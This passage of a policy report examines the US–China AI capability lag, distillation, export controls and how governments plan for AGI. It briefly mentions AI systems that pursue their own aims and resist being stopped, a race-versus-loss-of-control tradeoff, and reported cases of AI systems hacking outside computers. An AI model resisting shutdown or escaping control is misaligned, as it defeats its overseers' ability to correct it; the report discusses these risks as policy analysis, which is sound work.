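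CAISI then compared V4 with earlier American models. V4 most closely matched GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier, so CAISI took that as the lag. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 performed about as well as American models that were only about two months old.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PUMaC 2024, mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond, science | 96% | 90% |
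| SWE-Bench Verified, software | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench, unpublished software tasks | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private reasoning puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, cyber | 71% | 32% |

The models are close on well-known tests and far apart on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, the two tests whose questions CAISI describes as held back. DeepSeek may have tuned V4 to the public tests, or its training data may have contained some of the questions. The mathematics test is also too easy to separate strong models. These explanations don't fully account for the cyber result, because CAISI built that test from challenges on an existing public platform and V4 still did badly.

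The cyber result strongly affects the total. CAISI gave each of the five subjects equal weight, so one cyber benchmark counted as much as three mathematics benchmarks together. It also estimated V4's cyber score from only some of the tasks. Weighting every benchmark equally would probably have produced a shorter lag.

In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed American models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI thus saw the gap shrinking, while CAISI's trend lines showed a fairly steady gap of eight months.

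Moonshot's Kimi K3 illustrates how much the choice of test matters. It took first place on Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch in July. But a joint American and British assessment found it well behind the newest American models in cyber ability, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026).

Independent estimates cover a similar range. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Its comparison of open-weight and closed models shows a shorter gap for 2026, even though the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

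| Source | What it compares | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and public American models | About 8 months |
| AISI, cited by NDTV, July 2026 | Leading Chinese open-weight models and closed models | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average; range 4–14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
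| IFP, August 2026 | Chinese and open-weight models and the frontier | Around 8 months |

These estimates give the backward lag, which is the time since an American model first reached the level of today's best Chinese one. A government may care more about the forward lag, which is how long China will take to match today's best American model. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* defines the gap as the time one country needs to develop the same capabilities as another. The two lags can differ if growth changes. Suppose the leader has 16 times the follower's effective compute. If the leader's compute grew 15-fold a year while that gap opened, but the follower's will grow only eightfold a year from now on, the backward lag is about 12 months and the forward lag is 16. If new export controls caused the slower growth, a benchmark comparison made in the week after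 they took effect would not show the difference.

### DeepSeek as a test of the inference

DeepSeek's releases allow a rough check on predictions based on hardware. When the company released R1 in January 2025, it was about four months behind OpenAI's o1, whereas the formula would predict a lag of about a year for a 16-fold gap. Many investors concluded that advanced AI needed fewer chips than they had thought, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

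Much of the surprise came from DeepSeek's claim that it had trained a model for about $6 million. That figure covered the final training run of V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, but not earlier experiments, salaries or the cost of buying the chips. The run used about 2,000 H800 chips for roughly two months. A company may need far more hardware to discover how to train a model than to train it once, so the final run is a poor guide to the compute a rival needs.

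R1's timing may have helped DeepSeek too. OpenAI's o1 had introduced a new way of using reinforcement learning when developers still devoted little compute to the technique. If an American laboratory has 16 units of compute and devotes 5% to reinforcement learning, it uses 0.8 units. A Chinese laboratory with one unit can match that by devoting 80% of its compute to the same work. But if the American laboratory raises its share to half, it uses eight units, eight times its competitor's total. A laboratory with few chips can therefore catch up quickly just after a discovery and fall behind as others devote more compute to it.

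V4 fits that account. CAISI found it eight months behind in 2026, which is closer to the formula's answer but still shorter. Two releases are too few to settle the matter, especially since companies choose release dates for many reasons. But an analyst who estimated the lag from chips alone would have overstated it both times, and by much more for R1.

DeepSeek's models also became more competitive on cost. CAISI's earlier evaluation found that they trailed American models on cost, performance, security and adoption. By 2026, V4 cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI compared, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive across all seven. These comparisons use the prices developers charge, which may not match what they spend on chips and power.

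### How much does distillation matter?

Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee that Anthropic had reported over 24,000 accounts used by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for more than 16 million interactions that Anthropic judged to be distillation attempts. By September, according to Hindustan Times, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected over 180 million messages in five months.

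That is still little text for training an AI model. If each message contained 2,000 tokens, or word fragments, 180 million messages would contain 360 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 40 times as many. Distilled text therefore can't replace most of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. It is more useful in the later stages, where a small number of good examples can teach a model how to reason or write software.

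Distillation can improve a small model dramatically. DeepSeek trained one on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. IFP used such evidence to calibrate its estimate of how many months distillation saves, according to ChinaTalk, which calls the evidence useful but scarce. The experiment is limited as evidence because it involved a small model learning from a much stronger one, while a leading Chinese laboratory is trying to improve a model that is already strong.

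Analysts disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese AI developers. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks China's lag could almost double without it. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that output from leading models gives a new model an efficient start in reasoning, but denies that it is the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the impact of the first distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported as very mixed, and notes that nobody knows how much other use went undetected.

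Some Chinese executives worry about relying on distillation. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other firms' models. According to a Chinese press report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he argued that copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. With further training, a distilled model can sometimes surpass the one it learned from, but a company that waits for each new American model before improving its own will usually stay behind.

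American companies may now be unintentionally testing these views by making their models harder to distil. Anthropic says early evidence shows that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Once Chinese laboratories have used up the data they already hold, their lag should grow noticeably if distillation really saves six months, but change much less if Beren is right.

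The defences don't cover everything. When a customer uses Claude to write software, the customer can usually still see the commands it issues, and can test whether the code works. Chinese laboratories can therefore learn from Claude's actions without seeing its reasoning. About 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first report came from MiniMax, which concentrated on this kind of coding work.

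The test is also hard to interpret because the United States restricted rented compute in November. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Voice of America, as Lin reports, that measures against distillation affect the later stages of training, and so the updates between major releases, while limits on remote access affect the large pretraining runs that produce flagship models. Delays to minor updates in early 2027 would therefore point mainly to the loss of distillation, and weak or late flagship models mainly to limited access to chips. But a laboratory that lost both distillation and rented compute might delay all its releases at once.

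There are already signs of a wider gap. Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. But a recent change to the index's methods had slightly lowered Chinese models' scores, so the new scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

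### From better models to economic and military strength

Even when two countries have equally good models, the one with more chips can run more copies. A ministry with 1,000 chips might check a sample of suspicious network traffic, while one with 16,000 could check 16 times as much with the same model. For a task that needs only one good answer, such as designing a component, the extra copies would help much less.

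Armed forces can also use small models that need few chips. International Business Times' *China And The U.S. Are Clashing In The AI Race* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed over 80 Chinese papers and patents and found widespread use of distillation in documents linked to the People's Liberation Army. Distillation suits military equipment because it can transfer some of a large model's ability to one small enough to run on a vehicle or drone. Papers and patents are only evidence of research, though, which may never lead to a working weapon.

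How much a lag matters depends on what the AI is used for. A military that takes five years to buy and test a new vehicle may hardly notice that the software available at the start was eight months behind. Cyber operations move much faster. IFP estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double roughly every five months, or triple every eight. On that measure, a country eight months behind would have about a third of the leader's capability, though it could still do serious damage to a target that had not fixed its weaknesses.

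IFP expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. It treated the months before then as time for the United States to fix vulnerable software. A lead in chips has little defensive value if the government and companies don't use that time.

### Is compute decisive?

The case for compute is strongest for the most advanced models. At a House hearing, Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, called compute "the single most important input to winning", according to AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that export controls are really about AI and its growing need for compute. It says that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 processors and that a leading model might need millions by 2030. Clever engineering could make up for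 a shortage of thousands of chips more easily than a shortage of millions.

Anthropic also takes this side, in two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States keeps its compute advantage and democracies set the rules for AI. In the second, the United States leaves loopholes open and Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic competes with those companies and would benefit from tighter controls on them. Compute alone isn't enough in Anthropic's account, since the favourable scenario also requires measures against distillation and faster adoption in democracies.

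Other analysts consider adoption most important. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, judged that the spread of AI through the economy would "very likely" decide who benefits most from the technology, though the company could not tell which country was ahead. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that American policy has fixated on chips, cloud services and models, while China concentrates on spreading cheap open-weight models that are nearly as good as the best. For some uses, such as spotting faulty parts in a factory, a model eight months newer may add nothing.

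One can accept this argument and still believe in export controls. Rhodium attributes China's strategy largely to the constraints those controls created. A country short of chips has good reason to favour cheap models, but with more chips it might pursue the most advanced ones harder. Wide adoption also requires chips to serve users, as Moonshot discovered with Kimi K2.

Critics argue that export controls speed up Chinese self-reliance. TrendForce expects domestic products to take nearly 90% of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026, and DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's programming tools to Huawei's. Such changes may outlast the controls, because engineers who have rewritten their programs for Huawei's chips have less reason to return to Nvidia. But the 90% share is partly due to the lack of imports, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four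 years through 2030.

The controls may well do both, leaving China with less compute now and a stronger chip industry later. Whether that trade-off is good for the United States depends partly on when the most important advances in AI arrive. If they come before Chinese factories catch up, a temporary shortage could matter a great deal. If they take 20 years, the controls may mostly have taken a customer from American companies and given Chinese ones a protected market.

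In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian objects that this debate often treats every Chinese strength as a sign that the American lead is about to vanish. She argues that people mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. China's spare electricity, for example, is of little use to a company until its chips arrive.

If AI systems begin to do much of the research that improves their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, constant growth is the weakest assumption in the lag formula. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* puts this possibility at the centre of the current argument over export controls. Suppose the leader's effective compute grew 30 times in a year because AI had sped up its research, while the follower's grew 15 times. A 16-fold gap would become 32-fold. The follower could narrow the gap by copying the new methods,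 so the leader's advantage would depend on keeping them secret as well as owning more chips.

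## How do governments plan around artificial general intelligence?

Governments have begun to address AGI in laws, committees and exercises, but none appears to have published an official date for its arrival. One reason is that they don't agree on what would count as AGI. Two offices of the same government could test the same AI system and disagree about whether it qualified.

### Official definitions

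The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, used a very demanding definition of AGI in its 2024 annual report. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the Commission described AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that outperformed every scientist and programmer but lost to the best human negotiators would not meet this definition.

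Senator Mike Rounds set a lower bar for AGI in a July 2025 bill to create a Pentagon committee on the subject. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), defines AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Rounds didn't specify whether to compare AI with an average person or an expert. "Potential" could also cover a system that has not yet shown this ability.

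Suppose a government lists 100 cognitive tasks. AI can do 40 of them today and masters ten more each year. AI would pass Rounds's test in a little over a year, when it could do 51 tasks, and the Commission's test in six years, when it could do all 100. The gap between the two dates would be longer if the last few tasks were the hardest.

President Trump's definition is much broader than either. On 29 September 2026 he ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces in full, gives the new term the existing legal meaning of AI. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) quotes that meaning, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set,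 including a spam filter. AI researchers, by contrast, use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than the best human experts.

| Source | What a system must do | When it would pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Commission, 2024 | Match or beat the best people at every cognitive task | After it mastered the last task |
| Rounds's bill, 2025 | Have the potential to match or beat people at most cognitive tasks | After it mastered about half |
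| Defence act for fiscal 2026 | No definition, though the act names AGI | Officials would have to decide |
| Trump's order, 2026 ("Super Intelligence") | Make predictions, recommendations or decisions | Decades ago |

An official who hears that China is "two years from AGI" needs to ask which test for AGI the speaker has in mind. Translation can also cause confusion, because the term in China's current five-year plan can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.

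### The Commission's Manhattan Project

In the first of its 32 recommendations, the Commission asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI, The Washington Times (2024) reported. It also wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the goods they would need. Suppliers must fill orders with that rating before others.

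A priority rating would have helped less with chips than with most goods, because the US government can use one to move an order to the front of the queue at an American memory factory but not at TSMC's plants in Taiwan.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project has other weaknesses. The physicists of 1945 could test whether their bomb exploded, but artificial general intelligence has no such obvious test of success. The government also paid for nearly all of the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion at the time, or very roughly $35 billion in today's money. Private companies are already spending far more than that on AI. TSMC's planned investment in Arizona alone is several times larger.

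Congress does not appear to have created the programme. A year later, Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project, calling for an effort of similar urgency and ambition in his order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). He told the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data to train AI for research. But the mission's purpose is to speed up science, so it does at most part of what the Commission proposed.

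### The Pentagon's steering committee

Congress adopted a version of Rounds's idea in Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, list the section among the most notable of the act's nearly two dozen AI provisions.

Congress gave the defence secretary until 1 April 2026 to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. Members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the Pentagon's heads of research, purchasing and intelligence.

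News coverage such as DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) presented it as a committee on AGI. Its remit is wider, covering any AI system more advanced than those that now exist. The committee has to:

- write a policy for how the Pentagon evaluates, adopts and controls such systems
- analyse forecasts of AI progress over several time horizons, including new chip designs and the infrastructure that large-scale use would need
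- assess how adversaries may develop and use AI, including any pursuit of AGI
- work out how to defend against an adversary that has it

If the committee does its second and third tasks well, it would fill much of the gap left by the Annual Threat Assessments, which don't mention AGI. The committee could hardly judge an adversary's pursuit of AGI without a count of rivals' chips, though Congress did not ask for one.

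Congress also dropped the definition of AGI in Rounds's text, so the committee can choose its own or go without one. It removed his suggestion to pay for AGI with purchase commitments and loan guarantees, and required the committee to study whether people could override an advanced system. Together, these changes made the committee more cautious and less focused on acquiring AGI.

The committee must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must send its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to stress the committee's importance for competition with China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published anything from the committee since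 then.

The section expires on 31 December 2027, eleven months after the report is due. Unless Congress renews the section, nobody will have a legal duty to update the committee's forecasts, and AI forecasts go out of date quickly.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. His announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026), puts Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The other three leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office.

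The White House's AI task force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that it will also commission a report from the president's council of science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". That last phrase is probably the closest the administration has come to putting loss of control over AI on an official agenda.

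The force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. But its charter reportedly proposes studying whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about break-ins and attempts to bypass their safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the force lacks a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

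Accounts differ on the force's timetable. CNA reports that the White House established the group for 120 days, while Hindustan Times says the group has 120 days to report to Trump. If counted from the first meeting, either period would end on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the Pentagon committee's report is due.

Clayton's role could bring intelligence and AI planning closer together, since his office also writes the Annual Threat Assessment. So far, the force's published tasks mostly concern American laboratories and infrastructure, and none involves estimating a rival's computing power or when AGI might arrive.

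The Justice Department also announced a task force on 5 November, partly to deal with misuse of AI by foreign states, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Eight days later the Pentagon renamed its main AI office the Super Intelligence Office. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the office's existing programmes continue as before. A foreign analyst who found "Super Intelligence" throughout the next Pentagon budget might mistake the name change for the start of a US crash programme.

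Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflects what advanced systems can do. A narrower definition could make the term more useful to planners, but only Congress can put the definition into law.

### Planning by date

Some planners start from the year they expect AGI and work backwards. TSMC took more than four years to go from announcing its first Arizona plant to volume production, so a government that expects AGI in 2032 has time to build a chip factory first. One that expects it in 2028 would do better to buy finished chips and protect its computer networks.

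Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ too much to settle how governments should plan for it. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. The same month, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, estimated that AGI was five to ten years away.

Surveys of researchers have given later dates. In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined answer gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, 13 years earlier than in the group's 2022 survey. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests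 that a question's wording can affect the answer more than any evidence about hardware. These forecasts are also one to three years old, which is a long time in AI.

Compute offers another way to estimate a date. If a planner assumes that a milestone needs a training run some number of times larger than today's largest, the lag formula gives the wait, with that multiple in place of the ratio between two countries' compute. For a milestone that needs 100 times today's largest run:

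- At fivefold yearly growth: log 100 ÷ log 5 ≈ 2.9 years
- At 2.5-fold yearly growth: log 100 ÷ log 2.5 ≈ 5.0 years

A supply shock that permanently halved the growth rate would thus delay this milestone by a little over two years. But nobody knows whether the multiple is 100, and the table shows how much the answer depends on it.

| Compute needed, compared with today's largest run | Wait at fivefold growth | Wait at 2.5-fold growth |
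| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 2.5 years |
| 100 times | 2.9 years | 5.0 years |
| 1,000 times | 4.3 years | 7.5 years |
| 10,000 times | 5.7 years | 10.1 years |

At fivefold growth, uncertainty about the requirement leaves a 4.3-year range for when the milestone could be reached, twice the delay that the shock would cause for the 100-fold milestone. Even an intelligence agency that knew every detail of a rival's chip supply could not tell whether the milestone was one year away or six.

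Chip supply still affects the odds of reaching the milestone. If a planner considers the four requirements equally likely, the chance of reaching it within three years is 50% at fivefold growth and 25% at 2.5-fold growth. That difference could be a good reason to restrict a rival's chips, even though it doesn't establish when the rival would reach the milestone.

A short disruption matters much less than a permanent one. If growth fell to 2.5-fold for one year and then recovered, every milestone more than a year away would arrive about five months late. Even a year-long halt would delay them by one year, if growth then resumed at the old rate.

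Analysts can also use chip counts to spot unrealistic assumptions about growth. Suppose today's largest training run uses 200,000 H100-equivalents. A run 100 times larger and equally long would need 20 million, nearly as many as Epoch AI estimates Nvidia will produce in 2026. A run 10,000 times larger would need 2 billion, or about 87 years of production at the 2026 rate. Chip output will grow and companies can train for longer, but runs probably can't keep growing fivefold a year for the 5.7 years needed to reach that size.

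Better algorithms could make up part of the difference. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year, and the 100-fold milestone would be 1.7 years away. These calculations assume that enough compute will produce AGI with methods much like today's. If AGI needs a discovery that nobody has made, the formula doesn't apply.

### Planning by threshold

A government can decide what it will do when AI reaches a certain level, rather than plan around a date. It can define that level by compute or by a tested capability.

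President Biden's 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. About 32,500 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would reach that total in 90 days. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold and presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose a systemic risk.

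A compute threshold is useful because a company knows roughly how much compute a training run will need before starting it. Intelligence analysts can also estimate whether a foreign data centre is large enough for a training run above the threshold. But a fixed threshold becomes less meaningful as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, developers in 2026 could match a 2023 model trained with 10²⁶ operations using one twenty-seventh of the compute. About 1,200 H100s could complete the training in 90 days, and the new model would fall below both thresholds.

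*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order Trump issued in June 2026, uses tested capability to decide which AI models it covers. It gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified way to measure models' ability in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a licensing system.

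This threshold measures what worries officials, and developers can't avoid it by using a more efficient algorithm. However, evaluators can test a model only once it exists and only if they have access to it. American companies take part voluntarily, and a Chinese military laboratory certainly won't. Officials can download an open-weight Chinese model after its release, as they did with DeepSeek's. For a secret model, they would have to rely on estimates of the developer's chips and talent.

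The order covers only cyber skills, so a model could cross the threshold without being close to AGI. This is useful for planning because a model that can hack into power stations is dangerous even if it is weak at other tasks. A government could also use a compute threshold to decide which models to test, then use the test results to decide what to do about them.

### Planning by scenario

Scenario planners describe several plausible futures and look for policies that work in most of them. In October 2023 Britain's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030 in *Future Risks of Frontier AI*:

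- Unpredictable Advanced AI: powerful open-source models cause serious harm through misuse and accidents.
- AI Disrupts the Workforce: large companies deploy capable but fairly narrow systems, and people turn against automation.
- AI "Wild West": many moderately capable systems spread, including among authoritarian states and criminals.
- Advanced AI on a Knife Edge: a company releases a service it calls AGI, which passes the agreed safety checks, but people doubt that the checks are good enough.
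- AI Disappoints: progress slows and investors look elsewhere.

The British officials didn't assign probabilities to the five scenarios, and only the fourth involves a claim of AGI. They wanted policymakers to test policy ideas against all five. For example, Britain's plan to expand its public computing capacity looks valuable in the fourth scenario but wasteful in the fifth. Training more people to evaluate AI systems costs much less and would help in at least four of the five.

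Other planners give AGI more prominence. The workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. RAND runs exercises called Day After AGI, in which players act as senior members of the National Security Council and recommend a government response. Such an exercise can reveal, before a real event, that two departments each expect the other to take charge, but it can't show how likely the event is.

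Scenarios become more useful when planners agree on warning signs. Suppose a government gives a 20% chance to a scenario in which AI progress speeds up sharply. It decides that one sign would be a leading laboratory using most of its new chips for internal research instead of customers. It thinks this is 60% likely if the fast scenario is coming and 20% likely otherwise. If the sign appears, the chance of the fast scenario becomes:

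- (20% × 60%) ÷ (20% × 60% + 80% × 20%) ≈ 43%

That is still below 50%, but it might justify measures that looked too expensive at 20%. The government should decide on those measures in advance, because officials under pressure can always find a reason to wait for another sign. Detecting this sign also requires knowing how a laboratory divides its compute, which companies rarely publish.

### RAND's five problems

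In his Senate testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre 2025), Jim Mitre of RAND offered a way to plan for AGI without knowing when it will arrive. He asked what the government would do if an AI company announced a model that could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the best 1% of people. He based the testimony on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd. The Berkman Klein Center's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* summarises their starting point as the view that AGI is plausible enough to take seriously, although its pace is very uncertain.

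The table lists the five problems with an example of each. The last column covers how much an estimate of a rival's chips would help.

| Problem | Example | Use of chip estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wonder weapons | A cyberattack that disables an enemy's ability to retaliate | Some, since finding such a weapon may take a lot of compute |
| Systemic shifts in power | One country's science and industry grow much faster than others' | Considerable, because wide use of AI needs many chips |
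| Non-experts who can make weapons of mass destruction | A small group uses AI to design a pathogen | Little, because a downloaded model can run on a few chips |
| Artificial entities with agency | An AI system pursues its own aims and resists attempts to stop it | Little, because the system may be running on American chips |
| Instability | A government attacks because it fears that a rival is about to win | Considerable, though an overestimate could itself cause panic |

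Governments can plan for these problems without a precise definition of AGI, and the problems may arrive at different times. A model might help amateurs make a pathogen years before any system could run a company. Governments can start on some remedies now, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, protecting military networks and setting up emergency contacts with rivals.

In NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre warned that progress on one of these problems can make another worse. For instance, if the United States put its best models in secret government facilities, terrorists would find them harder to obtain, but China might assume that the United States was close to a wonder weapon. Rushing to be first could reduce the danger from a rival's weapon but leave less time to make sure the American system stayed under control.

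### Is there a finish line?

American presidents and advisers often describe AI as a race. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump said the country was in "a race with adversaries for supremacy" but didn't say what would end it. The Commission named the acquisition of AGI as the finish line.

The view that AGI is the finish line of a race depends on the leader's advantage growing after AGI arrives, through recursive self-improvement. A lead of a few months might then become too large to close, especially if the leader found a weapon that others could not defend against. On this view, the United States should restrict China's chips and build its own data centres as fast as it can, because a country that comes second might never catch up. Waiting for certainty would also be a mistake on this view, because the race might be over by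 then.

In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd call the threshold for AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable", and doubt that anyone would recognise it. They expect increasingly advanced AI to transform economies and armed forces whether or not a company has crossed that threshold. Recent experience also suggests that leads are short, since Chinese models trail American ones by only months. If that continued after AGI, the first country to reach it would have less than a year before another caught up.

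If Chan is right that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI, an American crash programme to build it before China does could persuade them to start.

Losing control of AGI is a separate danger from losing to a rival, because it comes from the system itself, whichever country builds it. ETV Bharat reports that researchers' warnings have followed cases in which AI systems hacked outside computers. A country that reached AGI first but couldn't control it would gain nothing from being first, and counting Chinese chips would not reveal this danger in advance.

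A hypothetical example illustrates the tradeoff between losing the race to AGI and losing control of it. Suppose the United States has a 60% chance of reaching AGI first if neither it nor its rival rushes, or if both do. Its chance rises to 80% if only it rushes and falls to 40% if only its rival does. The winner has a 5% chance of losing control if neither side rushes, and a 15% chance if either or both do.

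| Who rushes | US first and in control | Rival first and in control | Nobody in control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 57% | 38% | 5% |
| Only the United States | 68% | 17% | 15% |
| Only the rival | 34% | 51% | 15% |
| Both | 51% | 34% | 15% |

If the United States rushes while its rival stays slow, the rival's chance of winning falls by 21 percentage points and the chance of losing control of the AI rises by ten. Rushing then makes sense only if losing control would be less than about twice as bad as losing to the rival. If the rival is rushing, the United States gains by rushing too. But both countries do worse if both rush than if neither does.

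People who disagree about racing often disagree about these inputs. Someone who thinks control is nearly solved would replace the example's 15% with 6%, which would almost eliminate the case for slowing down. That case would be strong for someone who thinks a rushed system would escape control half the time.

An agreement to slow down could leave both countries better off, but each would need to know that the other was not secretly training a larger model. Tracking chips from the factory is one of the few proposed ways to check, so hardware estimates could be more useful for verifying an agreement than for forecasting. The Trump administration is wary of new international bodies. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that governments should avoid creating governance structures that could hold back innovation, according to Mondaq. Without an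 agreement, each government has to guess whether the other is rushing, partly from how many chips the other appears to be buying.

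## How accurate have estimates of this kind been, and what information is missing?

Historians can now check several past government estimates of rivals' production against what happened. Few estimates of AI chip production can be checked this way so far. The clearest case is the Commerce Department's upper estimate of Huawei's 2025 output, which was about a quarter of the later count. Older cases help explain how errors of that size arise, but they aren't a representative sample, because people write more about large failures than about estimates that were roughly right.

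### German tanks and flying bombs

Early in the Second World War, Allied analysts estimated German output by extrapolating prewar figures, by working out what equipment German units ought to have, and by questioning spies and prisoners. Ruggles and Brodie recall in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (1947) that the reports were so contradictory that an analyst could find support for any estimate of output. Analysts therefore fell back on whatever seemed reasonable to them.

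In early 1943 a group at the American embassy in London began to study the markings on captured equipment instead. Suppose a factory numbers its tanks from 1 upwards and its enemy captures some at random. *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024) gives the standard estimate, where M is the highest serial number seen and k is the number of tanks captured:

- total = M × (1 + 1/k) − 1

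The formula adds the average gap between captured numbers to the highest number. In an example from Scientific American's *How math helped the Allies win World War II*, 15 numbers with a maximum of 242 give an estimate of 257, and the true total is 271.

German tanks were harder to count because the authorities gave manufacturers separate bands of serial numbers and left some numbers unused. Two models never shared a block of 100, so a block often ended early when a design changed. The analysts measured this from the last two digits and reduced their totals to match. Among captured Mark II tanks, 42% had numbers in the first quarter of a block and only 10% in the last, whereas full blocks would have given about 25% in each.

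After the war, Ruggles and Brodie compared the results with German records:

| Month | Tanks per month, from serial numbers | Tanks per month, from German records | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 1940 | 169 | 122 | +39% |
| June 1941 | 244 | 271 | −10% |
| August 1942 | 327 | 342 | −4% |

Conventional intelligence estimates put German tank production at 1,000 a month in June 1940, about eight times the actual number. For 1943, they put tyre production at 900,000 to 1.2 million a month, when German factories were making about 186,000.

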